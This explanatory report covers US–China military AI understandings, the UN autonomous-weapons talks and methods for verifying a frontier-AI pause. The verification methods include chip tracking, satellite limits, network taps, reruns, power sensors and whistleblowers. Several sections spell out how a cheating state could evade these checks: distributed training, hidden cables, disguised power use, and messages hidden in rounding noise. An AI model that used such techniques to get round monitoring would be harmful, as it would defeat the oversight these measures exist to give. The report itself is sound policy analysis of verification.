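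The newest understanding is the least clear. In a television interview reported by AsiaOne after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A single drone strike would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither version specifies whether a person must study each target or may approve a hundred at once. Xinhua did not mention the understanding in its account of the meeting. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

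| Commitment | What exists in writing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action (2023) | One published text | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration (2023) | One published text | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint (2024) | One published text | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Similar sentences in two separate accounts | Agreed | Agreed | Not involved |
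| A Coruña declaration (2026) | One published text | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Humans in military decisions (2026) | No published text; Bessent's spoken account | Agreed, according to Bessent | Has not published a matching account | Not involved |

None of these is a treaty. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, so he evidently saw no conflict between the understanding and a race to build stronger models.

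### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary devices. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Their group of governmental experts has provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) states that no part of it is agreed until the whole text is agreed.

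Most governments wanted to go further on autonomous weapons in 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The United States and Russia were the main obstacles, and by September their opposition had led diplomats to doubt that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would agree on rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

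The review conference in Geneva ran past its Friday deadline into the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, under the draft at about two in the morning, governments were to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Its delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also described a softened agreement in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and reported that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for obstruction.

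The final mandate gives governments two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, and any party could block its adoption as a binding protocol at a later meeting. Løvold argues that this gave the United States and Russia what they had sought, and ABC News reported that both want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably.

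China has sounded more favourable to a ban than the other two, but it defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that hardly any army would want one. In a 2022 paper, it proposed prohibiting weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they are running and that can learn to exceed human expectations.

The talks show a risk in Beijing's call for AI rules based on "broad consensus" at the United Nations. If 128 governments had to agree on a training cap, Russia could weaken it as it weakened this mandate. The United States and China could agree on a limit between themselves much faster. Countries that want an autonomous weapons treaty can negotiate one outside these talks, as they did with landmines, but it would not bind the major powers that stayed out.

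### Whether military value rules out restraint

AI is already useful in war. According to the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet*, the American military used AI more extensively against Iran than in any earlier conflict. The systems it used included Maven, which analyses data from many sources and recommends operations. Some people conclude that no government will give up such an advantage.

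In 1995, members of the convention that produced the weak mandate in Geneva banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. China, Russia and the United States later joined the ban. Armies could give up these lasers fairly easily because they had other ways to disable an enemy, and they kept lasers for finding ranges and guiding bombs. The ban shows that states sometimes give up useful weapons, but frontier AI may be worth far more to them.

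Restraint also depends on how much a state risks by waiting for a human decision. A crew defending a ship from missiles may have only seconds, and a drone cannot receive approval if the enemy has jammed its radio. Requiring approval in those cases could lose a battle. A president whose submarines would survive a nuclear attack can wait for better information, so it is unsurprising that the United States and China put human control of nuclear use in writing first.

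Waiting has been valuable before. In November 1979 a training scenario on an American warning computer made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false. A machine that launched automatically on either warning could have started a nuclear war that neither government wanted.

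Commanders also want weapons to obey them. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation but rejected it and built one that left the final launch to officers in a bunker. Rival militaries have also cooperated to prevent dangerous incidents. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and mock attacks at sea. According to Xinhua, the American and Chinese militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

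These shared interests are good reasons to expect agreements on nuclear launches, false alarms and emergency calls between commanders, but much weaker reasons to expect a pause. A general who fears accidents may ask for more reliable AI instead, and a more reliable model is also a more useful weapon. The same interests favour pausing training only if leaders believe that nobody can yet make the strongest models obey. Leaders who believe that should worry more about a secret military programme than a commercial one, because fewer outsiders could notice a dangerous fault.

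An agreement could let armed forces keep using their existing AI models and train small ones for particular tasks, while applying the same compute limit to armies, intelligence agencies and companies. Each military would then give up only a future advantage, and only if its rival did too. It would still worry that the rival was secretly training a larger model, and neither the 2024 nuclear statement nor Bessent's understanding provides a way to check.

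## Finding and counting AI chips

A government that wants to know whether a rival is secretly training a larger model would do best to start with the chips, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them and nearly all come from a few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced processors, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which house AI chips.

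### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip goes through five stages, and inspectors could count something at each of them.

| Stage | What happens | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet light | ASML | Machines, and where each one is |
| Fabrication | Factories turn the wafers into processors | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production | Wafers, and the design on each |
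| Memory | Manufacturers stack memory that can feed a processor quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks, and who bought them |
| Packaging | A plant joins processors and memory into a finished chip | TSMC | Finished chips and their serial numbers |
| Data centre | An operator installs the chips in servers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Installed chips, checked against the serial numbers |

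Inspectors would learn most by tracking high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Most of the remaining wafers went into phones, computers and other products. Inspectors would therefore learn little from counting wafers without a record of the chip designs made on them, but they would have reason to suspect almost any unexplained order for advanced packaging.

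TSMC makes the silicon for a typical AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Inspectors at both stages would know months ahead how many chips to expect. They could also compare the number of memory stacks entering a packaging plant with the number of chips leaving it, since each chip model contains a known number of stacks.

Tracking lithography machines is meant to stop anyone from equipping a secret chip factory. Scher and Thiergart think this could probably prevent covert chip production for years. But a list of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines would miss Huawei's main supplier, SMIC, which makes AI chips with an older type of machine.

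Once the chips reach data centres, governments could declare where they are and keep a shared register of owners and locations. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, look for a random sample of serial numbers, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically feasible today, although it requires governments to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

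A chip could also report its own location. Servers around the world would send it signals and time the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret digital key. A government that extracted the key could put it in another device and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in present chips would withstand an attack by a major state, and in 2024 they expected secure versions to take at least two more years.

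### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that chips must be monitored wherever there are enough of them to violate an agreement. It divides the work into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips outside it.

To prevent misuse, inspectors who cannot tell what a data centre is running could, as a last resort, have its power cut off. Less drastic checks would let useful work continue. To bring new chips under monitoring, governments could track each one from the factory to an approved data centre and halt production at any factory that refused inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect preventing misuse and monitoring new chips to remain feasible even if a violation requires far fewer chips in future, because inspectors would already be watching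 each chip individually. However, they consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Hidden chips become harder to find as fewer are needed for a violation, because small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of those to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first. They also compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that they cover monitoring declared chips in much more detail than finding undeclared ones.

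Tracking new chips would make it easier to find hidden ones. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the day an agreement took effect, the hidden stock could not grow, and they would only have to find the chips a party had failed to declare at the start. They would have to keep searching if new chips continued to escape tracking.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that companies had sold about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to unspecified Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

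These figures estimate computing capacity in H100-equivalents, not the number of physical chips, so a chip twice as fast as an Nvidia H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, "roughly 25% of the world's total", so the total of 20.2 million must be in the same unit. Epoch works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and its *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), it corrected an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the unknown owners and to the total. The error was as large as the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

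A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the chips. That share dates from November 2025, when Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the time. Epoch has since located many more chips, and its *Methodology* puts its coverage on 3 December 2026 at 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

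A small nonprofit made this progress with purchased satellite images and public documents, and a government could do better. But most of the sites are in the United States, where companies file building and air-quality permits that anyone can read. For China, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the count of verified systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

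China would nevertheless have more chips to track in the United States than the United States would have in China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Applying the American share to the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents gives about 14.5 million. If inspectors lost track of 1% of those, 145,000 would be missing, more than the largest data centre in the world contained in September 2024.

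The total is also growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. Tracking that began in January 2026 would therefore have covered more than half of the world's AI compute by December. Each year of delay adds a larger batch of untracked chips that inspectors would have to find later.

### What satellites can find

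AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and typically has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. The site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

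A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and a satellite image would show nothing distinctive.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure is based on a single analysis from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish the detection limit precisely, and better images or more effort might reveal smaller sites. Recognising known data centres is also easier than searching a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms could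 send inspectors to thousands of factories and warehouses.

A search for cooling equipment may also miss some large sites. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch recognises these buildings because it has seen others like them, and it expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

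Less efficient chips are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies 170 megawatts to its computing equipment, roughly twice as much power per unit of computing as in the 10-megawatt example. A Chinese site using the same chips would reach 10 megawatts with only about 4,800 H100-equivalents.

Most proposed rules limit the total number of operations in a training run, so a small site can exceed the limit if it runs for long enough. As with Russia's smuggled chips, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need most of a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only days to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate, 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in a month. Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap of 10²⁶ but would be almost useless for the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. Their proposed agreement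 relies instead on registering and monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Researchers have published little about deliberate concealment, and intelligence agencies do not disclose how well they can overcome it. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents but say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) write in *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary for general readers, that a pause "seems enforceable" as long as a violation needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though concealment may raise that number. This caveat is important because a government breaking a treaty would almost certainly try to conceal its work, so the 10,000 figure is a better guide to finding companies that neglected to register than to catching a determined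 state.

### Evidence from power, money and people

Scher and Thiergart list other ways to find chips, several of which work without an image of the building. They include both measures that need a government's cooperation and national technical means, which do not.

Electricity records can help locate AI data centers, which use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, day and night. Most offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, so the records can only identify places to investigate. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and the records would omit any power a site generated itself.

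Financial and trade records can reveal chip purchases and sometimes identify the buyer. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) used Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 to look for restricted chips reaching universities and research institutions. Such records help most when the buyer has not tried to hide the purchase, and they seldom give the address where the chips ended up.

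Whistleblowers can reveal what a building is for, which images and invoices may not show. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. The whistleblower Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had run for more than fifteen years. A small project also has fewer employees who might talk. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to develop frontier AI or to design and make its chips, so inspectors could also ask where those people now work and investigate if several disappeared from public life.

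Intelligence agencies could intercept communications or break into computer networks. They would probably learn little from a training run's data traffic, because the chips exchange most of it inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

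These methods are most useful together, since unusual electricity use or a former employee's account may expose a site that looks ordinary from above. Inspectors would also have to work quickly, because the time available to respond shrinks during a pause and an annual count of chips could come too late.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Existing export controls give some indication of how well governments can track chips when buyers want to evade the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

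Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. It also multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The results were similar, but both depend on guesses about what investigators miss. Epoch assumed investigators had detected about 25% of the diverted chips and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

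The smuggled chips went to many buyers, so there is no reason to think they are all in one place. But a government could gather some of them, and 660,000 would be enough for 66 clusters at the satellite limit. An AI agreement might track chips better than export controls do, because China would be helping to enforce it instead of tolerating the trade. If Beijing wanted to cheat, though, it could use the existing sellers and shipping routes.

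Customs officers cannot find the chips that China makes itself, because those chips never cross a border. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is small compared with Nvidia's output, but one-eighth of it would be enough for a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. To keep count, inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories from the start of an agreement.

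China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory would make inspectors' job easier. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. But Huawei has avoided that limit by using foreign parts. An examination of its best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. An agreement that tracked only finished chips would miss such parts, so inspectors would also have to count stored memory and processors.

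### How a compute threshold wears out

Suppose inspectors can find any site above 10,000 H100-equivalents but nothing smaller, and that training a forbidden model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for a few months. At first, a violator needs a site ten times larger than the smallest one inspectors can find. But researchers keep improving algorithms and data, so the same model takes fewer chips each year. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this trend without giving a rate, so the table below assumes that the requirement either halves or falls to a third each year.

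| Years after the agreement begins | Requirement halves each year | Requirement falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 1,200 |

The requirement reaches 10,000 after about 3.3 years at the slower rate and 2.1 years at the faster rate. After that, a violator could train the model at a site too small for satellites to find.

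Better chips would shorten this time because the satellite limit depends on heat, and newer chips do more computing for the same electricity. If computing per watt also doubled every two years, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s after two years instead of 10,000. With the faster rate of algorithmic progress as well, the requirement would meet the limit in about 19 months.

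Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on the same model, could remove the margin on the first day. Ten sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each have as much computing power as one with 100,000. Connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building, so a company would normally avoid distributed training. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might accept the extra cost and delay to escape detection. They think inspectors may therefore need to monitor even fairly small data centres, and they expect a method that relies on finding large ones to become less reliable as distributed training improves.

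The parties could respond by lowering the compute threshold, which would make smaller training runs illegal but no easier to find. Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would not help much either, since AI chips generally last several years and the requirement could fall below the satellite limit in two or three. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would slow the fall in that requirement.

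The size of the site needed at the start also makes a large difference. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has about 1.1 million now. The current figure is roughly equal to all the chips that Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025. If a forbidden model needed a site of that size, the requirement would fall to 10,000 H100-equivalents in about 4.3 years at the faster rate of algorithmic progress. If a pause stopped only models beyond today's frontier and lasted a year or two, a single site capable of breaking it could therefore still be large enough to find when the pause ended. A pause lasting decades would outlast that advantage and depend on complete declarations at the start, informants, and limits on research.

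## Checking what data centres and researchers do

Suppose inspectors have counted every chip in an American data centre and matched the serial numbers to a register. The owner says the chips only answer customers' requests, which the agreement allows, and never train a new model. Inspectors cannot confirm this by looking, because a person in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

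Governments now rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) finds that the European Union, the United States and China require such reports, and warns that these requirements do not replace outside checks.

### From the declaration to the finding

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online for experts to criticise, describes how outsiders could check a data centre. It assumes that the owner is cheating with its government's help, and that the inspectors' government wants to steal the owner's secrets.

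The data centre's owner first declares which models the chips run and for what purpose. Engineers then divide the data centre into pods of a few hundred chips and put a network tap on every link between a pod and the outside world. The tap copies the passing data and turns each slice into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the data changes. The inspectors receive only the hashes, from which they can't practically recover the data. The owner keeps the data and a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as a customer's question or a file download.

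Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching data into a sealed evaluation room inside the data centre. Computers there check the data against the hashes and run the declared model again on the same question. The machine that reruns the model does not receive the recorded answer, so it cannot copy it. A separate, much simpler computer compares the two answers, and other software checks whether the work was permitted.

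The owner and the inspectors each use their own computer for the comparison, and a result leaves the room only if both computers produce the same result. If the sample passes, the inspectors learn little beyond that, and they do not see the customer's question, the answer or the model's weights. An owner who cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty.

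Inspectors can catch a lot of cheating by checking a small sample of records. If 1% of the records are false and every false record would fail the check, a random sample of 300 will include at least one false record 95% of the time, whether the data centre handled a million requests or a billion. If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. They can also recheck old records with better software, so false records that pass now may be caught later.

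### Training that leaves no record

A tap records only the data that crosses it. Some chips in a pod could answer customers while the others trained a model and sent nothing out until they had finished. A pod with 300 spare H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about 14 weeks to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors therefore also need to estimate how much computing the pod did and compare that with what the declared requests needed.

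Electricity use can help reveal AI training. During training, chips usually calculate, exchange results and start again in step, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training when it is hidden among declared requests. The only disguise that weakened the detector was varying the real work done in each round. That would probably make training less efficient, but a government might accept the loss. Training could also be harder to detect if the chips do not work in step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes a similar approach using the current supplied to the chips.

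A rerun may not match the original even when the owner is honest, because AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel and the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. An owner can blame a mismatch on rounding, or use the apparent noise to hide messages in ordinary answers. Statistical tests can limit how much information an owner hides this way but cannot rule it out, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). The paper proposes making the rerun match the original exactly, so that an owner would not be able to blame rounding for a mismatch.

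### Six layers of evidence

No single verification method is yet reliable enough for a treaty to depend on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

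One layer is inside the chip, where built-in security features could make it run only approved software and keep a protected log of its work. These features could eventually give the most precise evidence, but a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a log from an American chip, and insecure chips might have to be replaced. Network taps avoid much of this problem because they are outside the chips and monitor the data passing between them.

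A data centre's owner could evade a network tap by running a hidden cable around it. The hidden work would still use electricity, so power meters and other sensors may reveal that the chips did more than the owner declared. Separate trusted computers would rerun some of the declared work to check whether it accounts for the electricity used. If the owner also disguised the power use, an engineer who helped could still report it.

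Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence make up the other three layers. They require little new technology and can cover secret sites that have no tap or meter. Interviews may expose contradictions between the accounts of people who would never have come forward. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, leaving other governments to depend on their own intelligence agencies.

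Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but that a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed today would therefore depend mostly on people to verify compliance.

### Equipment that rivals can trust

An inspector who brings a tap into a rival's data centre has to convince the owner that it is not a spying device, and the owner has to convince the inspector that nobody has tampered with it. Taking the tap's chip apart would not prove it was sound, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without visibly changing the circuit. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and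 have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes placing AI hardware inside secure enclosures, which could surround a small group of machines or something much larger. It also proposes building a data centre, possibly in a neutral location, whose equipment and code both sides have checked. A country could submit confidential data to this centre, which would calculate whether the data met a rule and release only the result. Ordinary data centres would have verification hardware with a single narrow purpose.

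The working draft would avoid shared electronics. Each side would trust only its own computers, and the parts both had to trust would be simple enough to examine. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. The owner would use a splitter to see everything the inspectors' tap sends out and check that it contains only correct hashes. The owner's equipment would then retransmit the signal to remove any message hidden in its timing, and another splitter would let the inspectors check that the hashes had not changed on the way.

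*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind. When the design needs a random number, the two sides generate it jointly through a digital coin flip, so neither can choose it alone. Its gateway also removes messages hidden in the technical labels attached to network data.

These designs still depend on physical security. Someone has to watch who enters the data centre, which devices they touch and whether they add a cable. The owner also has to worry that a foreign government will recruit one of the guards. START inspectors could see whether a missile had left its base, but a technician can replace a small electronic component in minutes.

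### What is ready in December 2026

Some of the tools are already commercial products. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, is available on some recent Nvidia chips and works at limited scale for less sensitive tasks. The difficulty is making these tools work against a government prepared to attack them.

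| Method | What works now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Confidential computing for less sensitive tasks | Designs a rival state would trust, and their adoption in leading chips |
| Network taps | Copying and recording ordinary traffic | Secure taps for AI clusters, and analysis that can rule out undeclared work |
| Reruns | Small pilots | Large-scale use, and protection against falsified code and data |
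| Power sensors | Detection of some hidden training in research | Resistance to disguise, and better estimates of the computing behind a power reading |
| Shared or sealed data centres | Ordinary secure buildings | Equipment and code that both sides have checked |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Established methods | Evidence that they work against small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Ways to share findings without exposing sources |

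Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that were under way in August 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, was building a system to rerun work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing was operating racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team would try to cheat. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more convincing than a developer's own demonstration. Both pilots are tiny compared with a data centre holding the equivalent of a million H100s.

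Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons. These estimates assume that developers can spread training across many sites, that algorithms improve quickly and that armies use AI for secret work. If the last two assumptions are too pessimistic, some agreements may be easier to check than they expected. But five years is the full length of the pause Finke proposes, so if governments waited for the tools, their agreement would start about when his pause would end.

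Cost estimates are much vaguer. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts. The working draft sets a target for the whole system of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, those limits would be $1 billion and $100 million. The target for installation time is weeks or months. These are all design goals, and nobody has yet equipped a full-sized data centre this way.

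The optimism also comes from a small field. Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND and Oxford papers, and the working draft thanks Mauricio Baker and Aaron Scher for comments, each of whom worked on one of those two papers. The papers' agreement that verification is possible is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate teams would be.

### The US–Chinese paper of November 2026

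On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. It examines how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete claims that an outsider can check.

A pledge to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but an agreement could require each government to show that the chips in a named building had only run existing models since a certain date. Amodo gives similar examples, such as a claim that a company's research staff are using a particular model that has passed agreed tests. But Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors prove that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, someone still has to work out whether that limit makes the model safe enough.

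The joint paper presents three approaches as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For the claim about the named building, oversight could mean auditors who read its records and question its engineers. Proof could mean rerunning sampled requests, or a cryptographic calculation showing that the declared model produced the recorded answers. Infrastructure could mean taps, meters and secure enclosures. Auditors could find out why a cable had been unplugged for an hour, which a proof about the recorded traffic would not show, but no team of them could read millions of requests a day.

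The joint authorship shows that some researchers in rival countries can agree on a common vocabulary and publish it. Chinese scholars who write about national security with foreigners probably need officials to at least tolerate it. But neither government signed the paper, which calls for further engagement with public authorities. China's reply to Amodei two weeks later offered no inspections.

Another Chinese source, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, takes a similar position. The commentary, published on a Tsinghua University website, argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This makes it easier to imagine Chinese experts working with Americans on verification, but it is little evidence of whether the Chinese armed forces would admit inspectors.

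### Why a pause may have to cover research

Researchers could keep improving algorithms during a pause on training, and much of that work does not need a large data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those methods were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Around half Took less than about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would complete in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

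The other half needed more. Developers also report that many ideas fail in larger models after looking good on a few chips, and some of the most valuable improvements work differently at large scale. A secret team might therefore have to use more chips to find out which of its discoveries mattered, and that would make the team easier to detect. It is not publicly known how far a shortage of chips holds back frontier research.

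AI may also remove the need for a team of human researchers. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of human experts, and governments could keep track of many of them. But if AI models can do the research, a violator needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. It can then make more copies, which won't defect as human researchers might. A data centre's operator could truthfully declare that it was only serving customers while one of those customers used it to run thousands of AI researchers. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the model was being asked to do as well as whether it was being trained.

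### How governments could check research

Scher lists 28 measures, some of which prevent violations instead of detecting them. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find secret projects. Governments could offer informants money and their families asylum. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher in a Chinese or Russian military laboratory would take a far greater risk than an employee of an American bank, so the reward might have to include a safe way out of the country.

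Software could read the code and experiment records of companies that declare their work, and report only possible violations. Companies already use AI to look for bugs in code. But inspectors would have to confirm that the software had received all the code, and that nobody had tricked it or trained it to overlook violations. Human auditors could supplement the software by working at the companies, as American nuclear regulators have worked at power plants since 1978.

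If developers have to submit the code for every large training run, inspectors can also check the large data centres they already monitor for training methods that nobody had published or declared before the pause. A secret group that discovers a better method on a few hidden chips may want to use it on a much larger cluster to get the full benefit. The group could still use its discovery at a secret site, but it would lose access to most of the world's AI chips.

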